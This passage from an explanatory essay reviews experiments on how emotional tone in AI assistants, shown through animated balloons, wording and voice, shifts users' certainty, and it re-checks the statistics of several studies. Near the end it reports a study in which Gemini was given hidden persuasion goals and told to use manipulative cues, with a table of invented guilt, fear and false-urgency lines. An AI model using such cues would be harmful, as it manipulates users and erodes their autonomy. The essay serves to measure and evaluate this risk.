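Someone who moves from −3 to −1 keeps their side but becomes less sure of it, and in such cases the score measures what its name suggests. Someone who moves from −1 to +3 goes from leaning slightly one way to being completely sure of the opposite view. Their score is 4, twice the first person's, even though they became more certain. Three people in the table score 4, but one became less certain, one stayed as certain as before and one became more certain.

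A person who keeps their side loses certainty equal to their score. For a person who changes sides, certainty changes by the score minus twice the distance of their first answer from zero, which can be positive or negative. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

Side changes were common enough to affect the averages. About 14% of decisions changed sides, and each of these scored at least 2 points, because the smallest possible side change is between −1 and +1. Side changes therefore contributed at least 0.28 points to the average score, which was about 0.53 across the three groups. More than half of what the paper describes as a shift in certainty thus seems to come from decisions that people reversed.

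The angry balloon's entire effect could come from people changing sides. Suppose that people changed sides in 24% of decisions with the angry balloon, 11% with the sad one and 8% with the plain one, that each change scored 3, and that all other decisions together added 0.1 to the average in every group. The averages would then be 0.82, 0.43 and 0.34, almost exactly what Zhang and colleagues found, and about 14% of all decisions would have changed sides, as in the study. In this scenario the angry balloon has no effect on the certainty of people who keep their view. At the other extreme, the three groups may have changed sides equally often, and people with the angry balloon may have lost more confidence. Anyone with the raw answers could find out whether the angry balloon persuaded people to change sides or made them doubt the view they kept.

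The difference also affects whether the result is desirable. Zhang and colleagues hoped to make people less rigid, and they imagine using angry assistants for this in creativity workshops and negotiation training. That seems reasonable if a person moves from −3 to −1, but someone who moves from −1 to +3 after two sentences and an animation has become more rigid.

The score would be more accurately called "movement towards the assistant's position". *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of persuasion by chatbots, uses nearly the same measure and describes it that way. Its researchers measured the change in each person's attitude during a conversation, counted movement towards the chatbot's position as positive, and excluded three conversations that began at the neutral midpoint because those had no opposing direction. They also reported the absolute size of the change and made no claim about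 certainty.

### Checking the comparisons

The paper gives standard deviations of 0.123 for the angry and sad groups and 0.113 for the plain group. These are far too small to describe how much individuals differed from one another. A single change of sides adds at least half a point to a person's average over four dilemmas, and 14% of decisions changed sides, so people's averages must have varied more than that. The figures make sense as standard errors, which describe how precisely the experiment estimated each group's mean.

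If they are standard errors, it is possible to recompute each comparison. For the angry and plain balloons, the difference is 0.811 − 0.343 = 0.468, and its standard error is

√(0.123² + 0.113²) = 0.167

Dividing the difference by its standard error gives 2.80, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. The table shows this calculation for each pair.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% confidence interval | Recomputed p-value | Reported p-value |
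| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angry and plain | 0.47 | 0.14 to 0.80 | 0.006 | Below 0.01 |
| Angry and sad | 0.36 | 0.01 to 0.70 | 0.04 | Below 0.05 |
| Sad and plain | 0.11 | −0.22 to 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.171 |

Both comparisons that involve anger match the reported results, but the comparison between sad and plain doesn't. Its reported p-value of 0.171 hints at an effect, while the means imply 0.51, which is no evidence of one. The reported number is close to the standard error of the difference, which statistical software often prints next to the p-value, so it may be a copying error. In the paper's test for differences between the dilemmas, the F statistic also implies a different p-value, about 0.25 rather than the reported 0.110. Neither mistake changes which results are significant.

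The evidence for a difference between angry and sad balloons is weaker than the evidence for a difference between angry and plain ones. Researchers who make three comparisons often multiply each p-value by three, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. The p-values in the paper's later comparisons of men and women are consistent with this correction, but those in the table are not. With the correction, the difference between angry and plain balloons would still be significant (p about 0.02), but the difference between angry and sad balloons would not (p about 0.12).

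The standard errors also imply that the main effect is about 0.57 standard deviations of people's average scores. That is much larger than the effect of felt anger on risk judgements, which is somewhere between 0 and 0.2 even though those experiments used upsetting films and writing tasks. The estimate may be inflated, because with about 45 to 50 people per group, only differences above roughly 0.4 standard deviations could have reached significance. If the true effect is 0.2, a study of this size would either find no significant effect or overstate it by at least a factor of two.

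The analysis also didn't account for people's initial certainty. Someone who starts at −3 can only move towards the assistant, while someone who starts at −1 can move either way. Random assignment balances this on average, but with groups this small, one could easily have started with more people at the extremes.

### An angry assistant that seemed sad

At the end of the experiment, participants rated whether the assistant had conveyed anger and whether it had conveyed sadness, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

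| Balloon | Conveyed anger | Conveyed sadness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angry | 0.34 | 1.05 |
| Sad | −0.89 | 1.69 |
| Plain | −1.11 | 0.57 |

The angry balloon made the assistant seem angrier than the plain one did, by 1.45 points. But on average people barely agreed that it conveyed anger, and they agreed more strongly that it conveyed sadness. Even with the plain balloon, the assistant seemed slightly sad. The likely reason is the text, since people were rating the assistant as a whole, and an assistant that writes about beheadings and devastated families seems sad with any balloon.

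The label "angry" is therefore too strong. Users in that group apparently met an assistant that was distressed about the situation, with some anger mixed in. The sad assistant seemed even sadder and had hardly any influence, so sadness is unlikely to explain the effect. That leaves the angry balloon's moderate anger and its livelier movement, which the experiment can't separate because it had no balloon that was equally lively but unemotional. An and colleagues had already designed two candidates, one that rapidly expands and one that springs up with an exclamation mark, and their viewers rated both as exciting but neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

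### Five missing people and an adjustment for mood

Zhang and colleagues excluded five participants whose reading of the assistant's emotion didn't match the balloon they had seen. This can undo some of the benefit of random assignment. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that researchers often distort their results by dropping people based on something the treatment could have affected, or by adjusting for it.

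Suppose people who barely look at the screen tend to misread the angry balloon and also tend to ignore the assistant's argument. Excluding them from the angry group raises that group's average. The plain group has just as many inattentive people, but fewer of them fail the check because a plain balloon has less to misread. The angry balloon would then seem more influential than it is.

Only five people were excluded, so the possible distortion is limited. If all five came from the angry group and had an average score of zero, putting them back would reduce the difference between angry and plain from 0.47 to about 0.39, which would still be significant. If each had moved a full point in the other direction, the difference would fall to about 0.29 and probably not be significant. The exclusions alone are therefore unlikely to have created the result. They did make the balloons' emotions seem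 easier to recognise than they were, because the anger and sadness ratings left out the people who had misread the balloons.

Keeping everyone in the analysis also has a drawback. The simulations in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) show that averaging over all participants, including the inattentive, understates the effect on those who were paying attention. A common correction scales the effect up using the share of people who pass the check, assuming that the treatment did nothing to those who failed. This assumption was false in the simulations, and the correction gave badly biased estimates even when the check was almost perfectly accurate. The assumption would also be doubtful for balloons, since an eruption could startle a user who can't say which emotion it stands for. In any case, the effect on everyone who sees angry balloons is more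 useful to a company deciding whether to use them.

The adjustment for mood is a bigger problem, because it affects the whole sample. Participants described their mood in the final survey, after seeing all the balloons, and the main analysis held mood constant. But the appraisal-tendency framework is about the user's own emotion. If the angry balloon irritated people and their irritation changed their answers, holding mood constant removes that part of the effect.

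Suppose that inferences from the assistant's anger move people 0.47 points towards its position, while their own irritation makes them 0.10 points firmer. The true effect of the balloon is then 0.37 points. Fully adjusting for irritation gives an estimate of 0.47, which leaves out the firmness that the framework predicts.

The adjustment can also make an effect appear where there is none. If the angry balloon puts everyone in a worse mood, a person in the angry group who reports the same mood as someone in the plain group was probably more cheerful to begin with, so comparing people with equal moods means comparing more cheerful people with less cheerful ones. If cheerful people are easier to persuade, the angry balloon will appear to persuade people even if it had no effect on their answers. The same objection applies to adjusting for utilitarian beliefs, which participants also reported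 at the end, after an assistant had told them, over four dilemmas, about the deaths their choices would cause.

Asking about mood at the start would avoid this, but Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out that such questions can prime people to react differently to what follows. Zhang and colleagues could have reported the averages without adjusting for mood or beliefs, which would be a fair comparison because people were randomly assigned. Without those figures, it's hard to say how much of the 0.47 comes from the balloon.

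### Trust, closeness and the influence people noticed

The type of balloon made no significant difference to whether people trusted the assistant (p = 0.898), how close they felt to it (p = 0.918) or whether they thought it capable of sympathy (p = 0.206). Zhang and colleagues conclude that anger doesn't make for a bad AI. That is a little too strong, because they measured each outcome with a single question, and groups of this size would often miss an effect smaller than half a standard deviation. Still, the differences in trust and closeness were very near zero, so the angry balloon probably didn't cause the kind of hostility that would lead people to reject the assistant's arguments.

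Men and women differed in how much they thought the assistant had influenced their moral thinking. They answered seven questions about this, such as whether the assistant had reminded them to consider how their decisions might affect others. The table gives the average answers on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Balloon | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angry | 2.02 | 0.99 |
| Sad | 0.59 | 1.90 |
| Plain | 1.37 | 0.85 |

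Men reported more influence from the angry assistant than from the sad one, and women reported more from the sad assistant than from the plain one. The other comparisons within each gender were not significant. The groups must have contained only about 20 to 25 people each, so this pattern needs to be replicated. Zhang and colleagues wonder whether it reflects stereotypes that associate anger with men and sadness with women.

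People's ratings of the assistant's influence didn't match the changes in their answers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the angry balloon shifted both men's and women's answers. But women rated the angry assistant's influence on their thinking barely higher than the plain one's, and they rated the sad assistant's influence highest, though it had little effect on anyone's answers. This may be partly because the questions were about whether the assistant encouraged reflection, and a person can change an answer without reflecting more. A researcher who relied on women's ratings would have wrongly concluded that the sad balloon had the most influence.

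### Why people gave ground

The simplest prediction from the appraisal-tendency framework is that users catch the chatbot's anger and become firmer in their views, which would have made the angry group's average lower than the plain group's. It was 0.47 higher, and the confidence interval excludes any firming effect. Unless the adjustment for mood badly distorted the result, caught anger was not the main influence on these users. The result also counts against dislike of an angry chatbot as the explanation, because dislike predicts firmer views too.

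The results don't rule out the other explanations, which are that people inferred something from the displayed anger, felt guilt or fear, or paid closer attention to a moving balloon. The ranking of the balloons doesn't help separate these explanations, because anger implies a stronger objection than sadness does and the angry designs are also livelier. An assistant that sometimes agreed with people would have helped, but this one never agreed.

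The existing answers might still help show whether fear made people unsure or whether they treated the anger as evidence. If fear made them unsure, their second answers should cluster nearer to zero. If they treated the anger as evidence, some should have switched sides and become fairly confident. The reversal certainty shift combines these patterns, but the original pairs of answers would show them separately.

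People's first choices could help in a similar way. If users came to share the assistant's anger and directed it at the guerrillas, it should strengthen the assistant's case against paying and weaken its case for paying, because anger at kidnappers is a reason to refuse them money. If users instead took the anger as a sign that they had made a bad choice, its effect should be about equally strong whichever side the assistant argued. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in the balloon's effect between the four dilemmas (p = 0.182), but this doesn't answer the question, because each dilemma includes people who chose either side.

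### Did anyone get angry?

A defender of the framework can reply that the experiment never tested it, because nobody showed that users felt angry. Users barely agreed that the balloon was angry, and the discussion was about events that weren't happening, so they may have stayed calm. Photographs of angry faces are presumably more provoking than a chat balloon, yet in the experiment by Habib and colleagues they raised viewers' own anger by only about half a standard deviation.

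This is a fair defence, and the survey could have tested part of it. On one of the four mood questions, people placed themselves between "irritable" and "pleased", but the paper doesn't report the answers for each group. If the angry group was no more irritable than the plain group, the balloon probably changed people's answers without making them angry. The questions would be less useful for telling anger from other unpleasant feelings, because all four run from a bad feeling to a good one. They mostly measure valence, and according to the framework, valence alone is not enough to predict judgement.

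A defender of the framework could also argue that some users did become angry and that this made them careless rather than stubborn, so those who assume that an AI knows best went along with it. The result would then support the framework. But if anger can make users either firmer or more compliant depending on what they think of the assistant, the framework can't be used to predict how an angry balloon will affect users until someone has measured both users' anger and their opinion of the assistant.

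The defence that users stayed calm is more convincing, but it also limits what the framework can explain. If balloons like these don't make people angry, a theory of felt anger can't explain why they change people's answers. If they make people only slightly angry, the resulting increase in certainty may be too small to detect. In the earlier worked example, felt anger added only 0.06 standard deviations of certainty, and the margin of error in this experiment was about 0.4.

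## Emotion carried by words

In the balloon experiment, everyone read the same replies and only the balloons differed. When words carry the emotion, experimenters can't separate it from the content. Changing the tone means changing the words, and different words usually make different claims.

Suppose the couple who want the house near the river ask a chatbot whether they should pay for a building survey first. The table gives one piece of advice in four wordings.

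| Wording | Message | What changes besides the emotion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | Get a survey before you buy. Houses near rivers often have damp. | Nothing (the version for comparison) |
| Confident | You definitely need a survey before you buy. There is no doubt that houses near rivers often have damp. | The advice sounds surer |
| Angry | It's disgraceful how sellers hide damp. Get a survey before you buy. Houses near rivers often have it. | The message accuses sellers and states the accusation as a fact |
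| Sad | It's heartbreaking how many people lose their savings on damp houses. Get a survey before you buy. Houses near rivers often have it. | The message implies that large losses are common, but blames nobody |

If the angry version makes the couple surer that they need a survey, they may have caught the anger or inferred something from it. They may also have noticed a new reason to get a survey, which is more useful if sellers hide damp. In that case, a calm sentence about dishonest sellers might have worked just as well. The sad version also adds a reason. Only the confident version adds no new claim about houses, although "definitely" indicates how strong the chatbot's case is supposed to be.

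The added claims also make it harder to decide whether the influence is manipulative. Unlike the erupting balloon, an angry sentence can give the user relevant information. If it is true that sellers hide damp, a couple who order a survey because they were told so are reasoning well. An evaluator would have to check the claim before calling the anger manipulative.

A writer could remove most of the added content by changing the message to "For heaven's sake, get a survey before you buy." This accuses nobody, but the couple have to guess what the anger is about. It could be about dishonest sellers, which is a reason to get the survey, or about the couple's own carelessness, which might make them feel guilty or just dislike the chatbot.

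### Which words make readers angry

If appraisals cause emotions, a message could make readers angry without using angry words, by describing an event the way an angry person would appraise it. *Feeling within reason* (Rebasso, 2023) reports two preregistered experiments that tested this in the Netherlands, with 1,842 people in 2020 and 1,325 in 2021.

Participants read short information sheets about five political issues, such as pesticides in rivers and addiction to painkillers. The sheets varied in whether they presented the consequences as certain, how controllable they made the problem seem, and whether they named someone responsible. In the sheet on falling vaccination rates, for example, participants read either that the fall had doubled measles and polio cases or that experts didn't yet know whether the fall was connected to cases of these diseases. They also read either that "reckless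 parents who do not vaccinate their children" were to blame or that the decline was a problem for everyone. After each sheet, participants picked the emotions they felt from a list and rated their strength from 0 to 100.

| What the message made clear | Effect on anger in 2020 (standard deviations) | Effect on anger in 2021 (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone is responsible | 0.20 | 0.08 |
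| The consequences are certain | Not significant | 0.07 |
| People can control the problem | None | −0.05 |

Only blame raised anger in both experiments, which fits Ellsworth and Smith's evidence that blame is more central to anger than certainty is. Judging by the reported standard errors, blame raised anger by about six points on the 100-point scale in the first experiment and about one point in the second. If each standard deviation of anger raised certainty by 0.2 standard deviations, as in the earlier example, even the six-point effect would make readers only 0.04 standard deviations more certain.

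Appraisal theories also hold that anger comes from a combination of appraisals. In the second experiment, messages that combined certainty, control and blame raised anger by 0.07 compared with all the other messages. Adding up the three separate effects predicts about 0.06, so combining them seems to have had no extra effect.

Overall, messages that presented a problem as uncertain and beyond anyone's control did not make readers more anxious, although they were expected to. Readers did report anxiety, about twice as much as anger in the first experiment, but no set of appraisals produced it reliably across the issues. Naming someone responsible made readers slightly less anxious in both experiments, which was the most consistent result and one that Rebasso had not predicted. If an angry message that blames someone weakens a user's confidence, fear is therefore a less likely explanation.

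Wording that sounded certain did not make readers feel more certain either. In the second experiment, it made no difference to how well participants said they understood the consequences of the last issue they had read about. It had raised their anger slightly, apparently without changing the appraisal that was supposed to produce it. However, participants gave this rating for only one issue, so the experiment could have missed a small change. Rebasso also suggests that people may have little conscious access to their own appraisals.

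Even these messages don't fully separate appraisals from emotional language. "Reckless" is an insult as well as an accusation, and readers may have reacted to the insult. In pretests, some sentences meant to change one appraisal also changed another.

### A gloomy chatbot and a donation

Language models can affect how users feel. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in the UK and the EU chat for three minutes with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The researchers wrote prompts for eight personalities, one for each combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then imagined having €10 and decided how much to give.

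People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot were in a worse mood afterwards than those who talked to an optimistic one, by 1.85 points on the researchers' scale. They also felt less in control, and they rated the chatbot as less trustworthy and less competent. This study gives better evidence than the balloon experiment that users' own feelings changed. But the researchers measured how pleasant, aroused and in control people felt, not whether they were sad, afraid or angry.

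The eight chatbot personalities did not differ significantly in how much money they raised (p = 0.07). Pessimistic chatbots tended to raise more than optimistic ones, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.053, calculated from the reported statistic) and accounted for about 1% of the variation in donations.

This is surprising because each additional point of better mood went with €0.52 more in donations. If mood had caused this difference, the pessimistic chatbots should have reduced donations by about 1.85 × 0.52 = €0.96 per person, but donations tended to rise. An evaluator who knew only that a chatbot worsened people's mood, and that people in a worse mood give less, would have predicted the wrong direction.

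One reason may be that the correlation comes from differences between people. Someone who loves animals may both enjoy the conversation and give generously. The order of the questions may matter too. Participants filled in the final questionnaire after choosing an amount, and a generous choice may have cheered them up.

Genç and colleagues suggest that people gave money to relieve the bad mood the chatbot had caused. They didn't test whether mood accounted for the donations, and psychologists dispute the theory that people help others to relieve their own bad moods. If they are right, a felt emotion changed the decision by changing what people wanted rather than how certain they felt. Lerner, Small and Loewenstein's finding that sad people pay more for things has a similar explanation.

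A simpler explanation is that the pessimistic chatbots gave people different reasons to donate. They had instructions to focus on loss and death and never mention hope, while the optimistic ones had to focus on success stories. All of them were also told to make up realistic data and stories to suit their personality. A charity whose animals are dying seems to need money more urgently than one that is doing well, and a donor could conclude that in any mood. The experiment can't separate this from an effect of tone. It also had no neutral chatbot, so the difference, if real, could come from optimism lowering donations rather than pessimism raising them.

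People can also think more highly of an adviser without acting any differently. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or without advice. Participants found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring decisions, and presumably for measuring how certain people are of them.

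### Angry text and angry faces

*The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents* (de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, 2011) compared anger in words with anger in a face. The study recruited 150 people from a business school to sell mobile phones to an agent they were told was a computer. After the participant's first, third and fifth offers, the agent showed anger, happiness or no emotion, either with an animated face or with a typed sentence. One angry sentence was "I am starting to get really angry", and a neutral one was "Here is my next offer".

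The table gives the average amount that participants conceded between their first and last offers, out of a possible 760 points.

| Agent's emotion | Shown in text | Shown in a face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Happiness | 44 | 55 |
| None | 111 | 91 |
| Anger | 180 | 128 |

People conceded significantly more to angry agents than to happy ones, and the researchers found no significant difference between text and faces. This is weak evidence that the two work equally well. Compared with no emotion, anger raised concessions by 69 points in text and 37 in a face. Given the standard deviations, the true effect in text could be from about 85 points smaller than the effect in a face to about 150 points larger. With text and faces combined, the difference between anger and no emotion was not significant either (p = 0.16).

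Following earlier studies, the researchers also left out 24 people who reached a deal before the sixth round. Each group began with 24 to 27 people, but only 18 remained in the group that read angry text and 16 in the group that saw a happy face. The agent's emotion may have affected who settled early, so the remaining groups may not be comparable. If some people gave in quickly to the angry text, for example, the analysis left out those the text had influenced most.

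In a negotiation, an angry face conveys that the offer is too low. An angry sentence adds little to this because both sides already know what they are arguing about. In a discussion of a ransom or a survey, an angry sentence can introduce new facts and accusations, so there is less reason to expect it to have the same effect as an angry face.

The target of the anger also matters. de Melo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Steinel, van Kleef and Harinck in which an opponent's anger won concessions only when it was directed at the offer, not the other negotiator. Participants in the 2011 experiment mostly thought the agent's emotions were about their offers. Text can make the target of anger clearer than a face can, but a writer can also redirect the anger from the problem to the reader by changing a few words.

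The experiment applies only partly to current language models. It suggests that people can respond to anger in text from something they know is a machine. But the agent followed a script and showed the same emotion however good the offer was. A current model can object to a particular argument and explain why, so its replies contain much more besides emotion that could explain an effect. The researchers also measured concessions rather than certainty.

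Users may not encounter much anger from chatbots. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) analyzed conversations with companion chatbots and found that the chatbots expressed less anger and disgust than their users, and more joy, optimism, sadness and pessimism. So testing an angry chatbot probably shows more about what a developer could build than about what people usually encounter. Sadness is more common in practice, but the appraisal-tendency framework is least useful for predicting how it affects certainty.

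### Sounding sure

Angry people often write with certainty, so a reader may respond to an angry message's confidence rather than its anger. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested the effect of confident wording alone. They showed 304 Americans AI responses about factual claims and matters of opinion. They had a language model rewrite each response with hedges such as "I'm not sure", with assertive phrases such as "undoubtedly", or with neither, without changing its content.

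Participants marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after reading the response. The scale had no midpoint, so they had to take a side. If xᵢ is the first answer, xₚ the second, and a is 1 when the AI supports the claim and −1 when it opposes it, then

belief shift = a × (xₚ − xᵢ)

This score is much like the balloon experiment's and also mixes changes of side with changes of certainty. But Wu and colleagues counted changes of side separately, and their AI sometimes agreed with people. In 21% of all responses, people switched to the AI's side. In only 9%, they kept an opposing view but became less sure of it. In another 29%, they already agreed with the AI and became surer.

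Neutral wording moved people most, by an average of 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for confident wording and 10.6 for hedged wording. Neutral wording also made people more likely to change sides than hedged wording did, while confident wording had no significant effect on this. A rough calculation from the reported coefficients gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the difference in shift between neutral and confident wording, so that difference is probably real but not firmly established.

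The effect of sounding sure therefore depends on the comparison. If an angry message sounds very confident, its confidence should make it more persuasive than a hedged message but slightly less persuasive than a plain one. An experimenter who compared it with a hedged message might mistake an effect of confidence for an effect of anger. If the comparison were a plain message, the confidence could hide part of the anger's effect.

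Plain wording may persuade people because they take it as confident. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had bilingual people decide whether to rely on an AI's answer to a difficult trivia question or look it up. They note that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on answers with phrases expressing certainty. They also found that the same people were more likely to ignore expressions of doubt in Japanese than in English. Two messages that differ only in emotion in one language may therefore also differ in apparent confidence after translation.

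Even small changes in content could outweigh these effects of tone. Wu and colleagues found that responses with more facts, sources and statistics moved people about 3.7 points further, while neutral and confident wording differed by only 2.4 points. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which used different tasks, reports that assistants arguing for a wrong answer shifted people's confidence towards it by 29 percentage points on average. If an angry message contains a slightly better argument than its neutral counterpart, the argument could easily account for the whole difference in their effects.

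*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured how certain people were of their own decisions when they checked facts with an AI that displayed its certainty as a number. They rated their confidence at about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. This suggests that an adviser's certainty affects people's own. However, the AI may also have been more certain about easier claims, which would have made people more confident even without its help.

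Showing people where a model is unsure can also make them doubt themselves. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. With one of them, users' confidence in their own answers was lower than with no uncertainty display (4.09 against 4.28 on a five-point scale), while their confidence in the AI's answers was higher (3.52 against 3.24). This result was exploratory, but it shows why a questionnaire should measure the two kinds of confidence separately, since a message can lower one and raise the other.

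Wu and colleagues also measured how strongly people held their beliefs. But they tested wording only for its effect on whether people switched sides or moved towards the AI's position, so their results don't show whether confident wording makes people surer of whatever they decide.

It is also hard to change a chatbot's emotional tone without changing how confident it seems. Before their donation experiment, Genç and colleagues asked 193 people to identify the chatbots' personalities. When a chatbot was supposed to be optimistic and submissive, only about a quarter recognised it as submissive. The researchers suspect its cheerfulness made it seem confident, even though its prompt told it to speak hesitantly. An angry tone could hide hesitation in the same way.

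### Tone, emoji and voice

Recent experiments on emotional tone have mostly measured what people think of the chatbot. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025) had about 30 people rate a chatbot that was sensitive to users' emotions and one that was not. The emotion-sensitive chatbot scored higher on trust (4.14 against 3.13 on a five-point scale) and on having the knowledge to answer questions (4.36 against 3.44). If users infer that a chatbot with a better manner also knows more, they may give its opinions more weight. However, these ratings don't show whether users become more certain of their own opinions.

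Users can also read a different emotion into a message than software detects. In *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025), a study of Robert, a chatbot in China, automated tools often classified the chatbot's comments as positive, but some users found the same comments sarcastic or dismissive. Exchanges that began pleasantly sometimes ended in anger. An experimenter who relies on a classifier to confirm that a message is cheerful could therefore be testing a message that participants find insulting.

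Adding an angry face to a message leaves its wording unchanged, which would seem to solve the main problem with text. But the existing studies of emoji are about customer service and similar uses. In *Assessing the impact of emojis in personality-imbued chatbots* (2025), 153 students tried academic advice chatbots with and without emoji. The emoji made them less willing to use the chatbots but did not affect their trust. *The effect of non-facial emojis-text congruency on user satisfaction in chatbot interactions* (2025) is about how the match between emoji and text affects users' satisfaction and how competent the chatbot seems. Neither paper lists decision certainty as an outcome.

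The tone of a synthetic voice can also change while the words stay the same. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and hesitant female voices in Mandarin. An authoritative voice raised the share of people choosing the option it promoted from 22.7% to 77.3% when they wanted an answer to a question, and from 2.9% to 61.7% when they were shopping. Emotional and friendly voices often worked best at moderate intensity, and exaggerated urgency could provoke resistance.

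These effects are very large for a change of voice, and with only 36 participants they need replication before anyone relies on their size. The researchers measured choices, intentions and trust, so the results don't show whether participants were more certain of their choices. The most striking figures also come from the authoritative voice, which conveys confidence more than emotion. Using the same words in each voice avoids the extra claims that angry wording adds, but an angry voice may still sound more certain than a calm one.

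## What current tests of manipulative AI measure

Researchers who compare voices or wordings want to know whether one feature of a message changes what people think. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know, more broadly, how often the model manipulates people and how much difference the manipulation makes.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage manipulation does to a person's ability to think and decide for themselves. A fitness coach who shames a client into exercising causes process harm even if the client ends up healthier. Outcome harm comes from what the person goes on to believe or do, and honest persuasion can cause it too. For example, someone might give a parent good reasons to serve a nutritious meal without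 knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind use propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues, as a proxy for process harm. Their proxy for outcome harm is efficacy, which is how much an interaction changes people's beliefs or behaviour. Researchers can measure propensity from transcripts, but they need human participants to measure efficacy. Efficacy is an imprecise proxy because a change of mind may be harmless or may come from a good argument.

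### Testing Gemini on 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health. Participants marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and marked their view again. The policy topics included whether the police should use live facial recognition. In finance, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one of which was more effective but had a greater risk of side effects.

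About a third of the participants chatted with a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for facial recognition, and instructions to use manipulative cues to achieve it. Another third chatted with a version that had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told this version not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Conversations in both groups lasted at least five exchanges. The remaining participants had no chatbot and turned over cards that argued mostly for one side.

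Participants could then act on their final view. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about £3 to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and stake about £1 extra on the investment strategy they had chosen. In health, they could ask for a consultation and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants believed their decisions affected their pay.

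The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues drawn from work by El-Sayed and colleagues. The examples in the table are invented and show a chatbot arguing for facial recognition.

| Cue | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Appeal to guilt | If you oppose this, you are abandoning missing children. |
| Appeal to fear | Without it, an attack on your station is only a matter of time. |
| Othering and maligning | Only people with something to hide object to this. |
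| Doubt in one's environment | The newspapers will never tell you the truth about crime. |
| Doubt in one's own perception | You can't trust your own sense of how safe your street is. |
| False promise | Once the cameras are up, nobody will ever rob you again. |
| Social conformity pressure | Everyone sensible in your town already supports it. |
| False urgency or scarcity | You have to decide today or it will be too late. |

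The team had a language model label the cues in every reply from the policy experiments. Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt were the most common cues.

Even the version of Gemini with the 8.8% rate had a hidden goal, so that figure doesn't estimate how often Gemini manipulates people in ordinary use. Akbulut and colleagues also simulated conversations in which Gemini only had to help a user reach a decision, and the rate was 1.9%. But results with simulated users don't reliably predict results with real ones. The two persuasive versions had rates of 64.5% and 22.3% with simulated users, more than twice their rates with people.

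The labels are less reliable in difficult cases. The labelling model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set of replies, which an earlier version of the model had flagged. Experts who reviewed a small sample barely agreed with the model (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they agreed even less with the lay raters (−0.046). Disagreement is to be expected for a cue like an appeal to fear, which the researchers define as exaggerating or inventing a danger, because a rater has to know how serious the danger really is to recognise one.

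### More manipulation, similar results

The table gives the main results as percentages calculated from the published counts. The figures for changing sides cover people who began on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards, and the figures for a much stronger view cover those who began neutral or on the same side.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only a goal | Cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
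| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: much stronger view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed preferred fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: much stronger preference | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: staked the extra bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: much stronger preference | 59% | 50% | 58% |
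| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Both versions of Gemini moved people more than the cards did in policy and finance, although the difference in policy donations was not significant. But a chatbot, unlike a set of cards, can answer questions and respond to a person's particular doubts. That alone may make it more persuasive, so the result doesn't show that manipulation worked.

The comparison between the two versions of Gemini is more informative about manipulation. In the policy experiments, the instructions more than tripled the share of replies with a cue. If cues had been spread randomly across five replies, about 84% of people would have seen at least one in the manipulative version, compared with 37% in the other. But the share of people who changed sides differed by less than 4 percentage points between the versions. Given the number of participants, the instructions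 could have lowered that share by as much as about 2 points or raised it by as much as about 10.

In health, 55% of people changed their preference when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, against 41% when it didn't. This is the strongest sign in the study that the instructions mattered, but the researchers didn't count cues in the health conversations because they had checked their labelling model only on policy. Participants found the version without the instructions less knowledgeable (2.78 against 3.32 on a five-point scale) and less helpful, so it may just have argued badly. The researchers describe the rule against deception only for that version, so the version told to manipulate may have gained an advantage by making things up.

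### Fear and guilt went with less change

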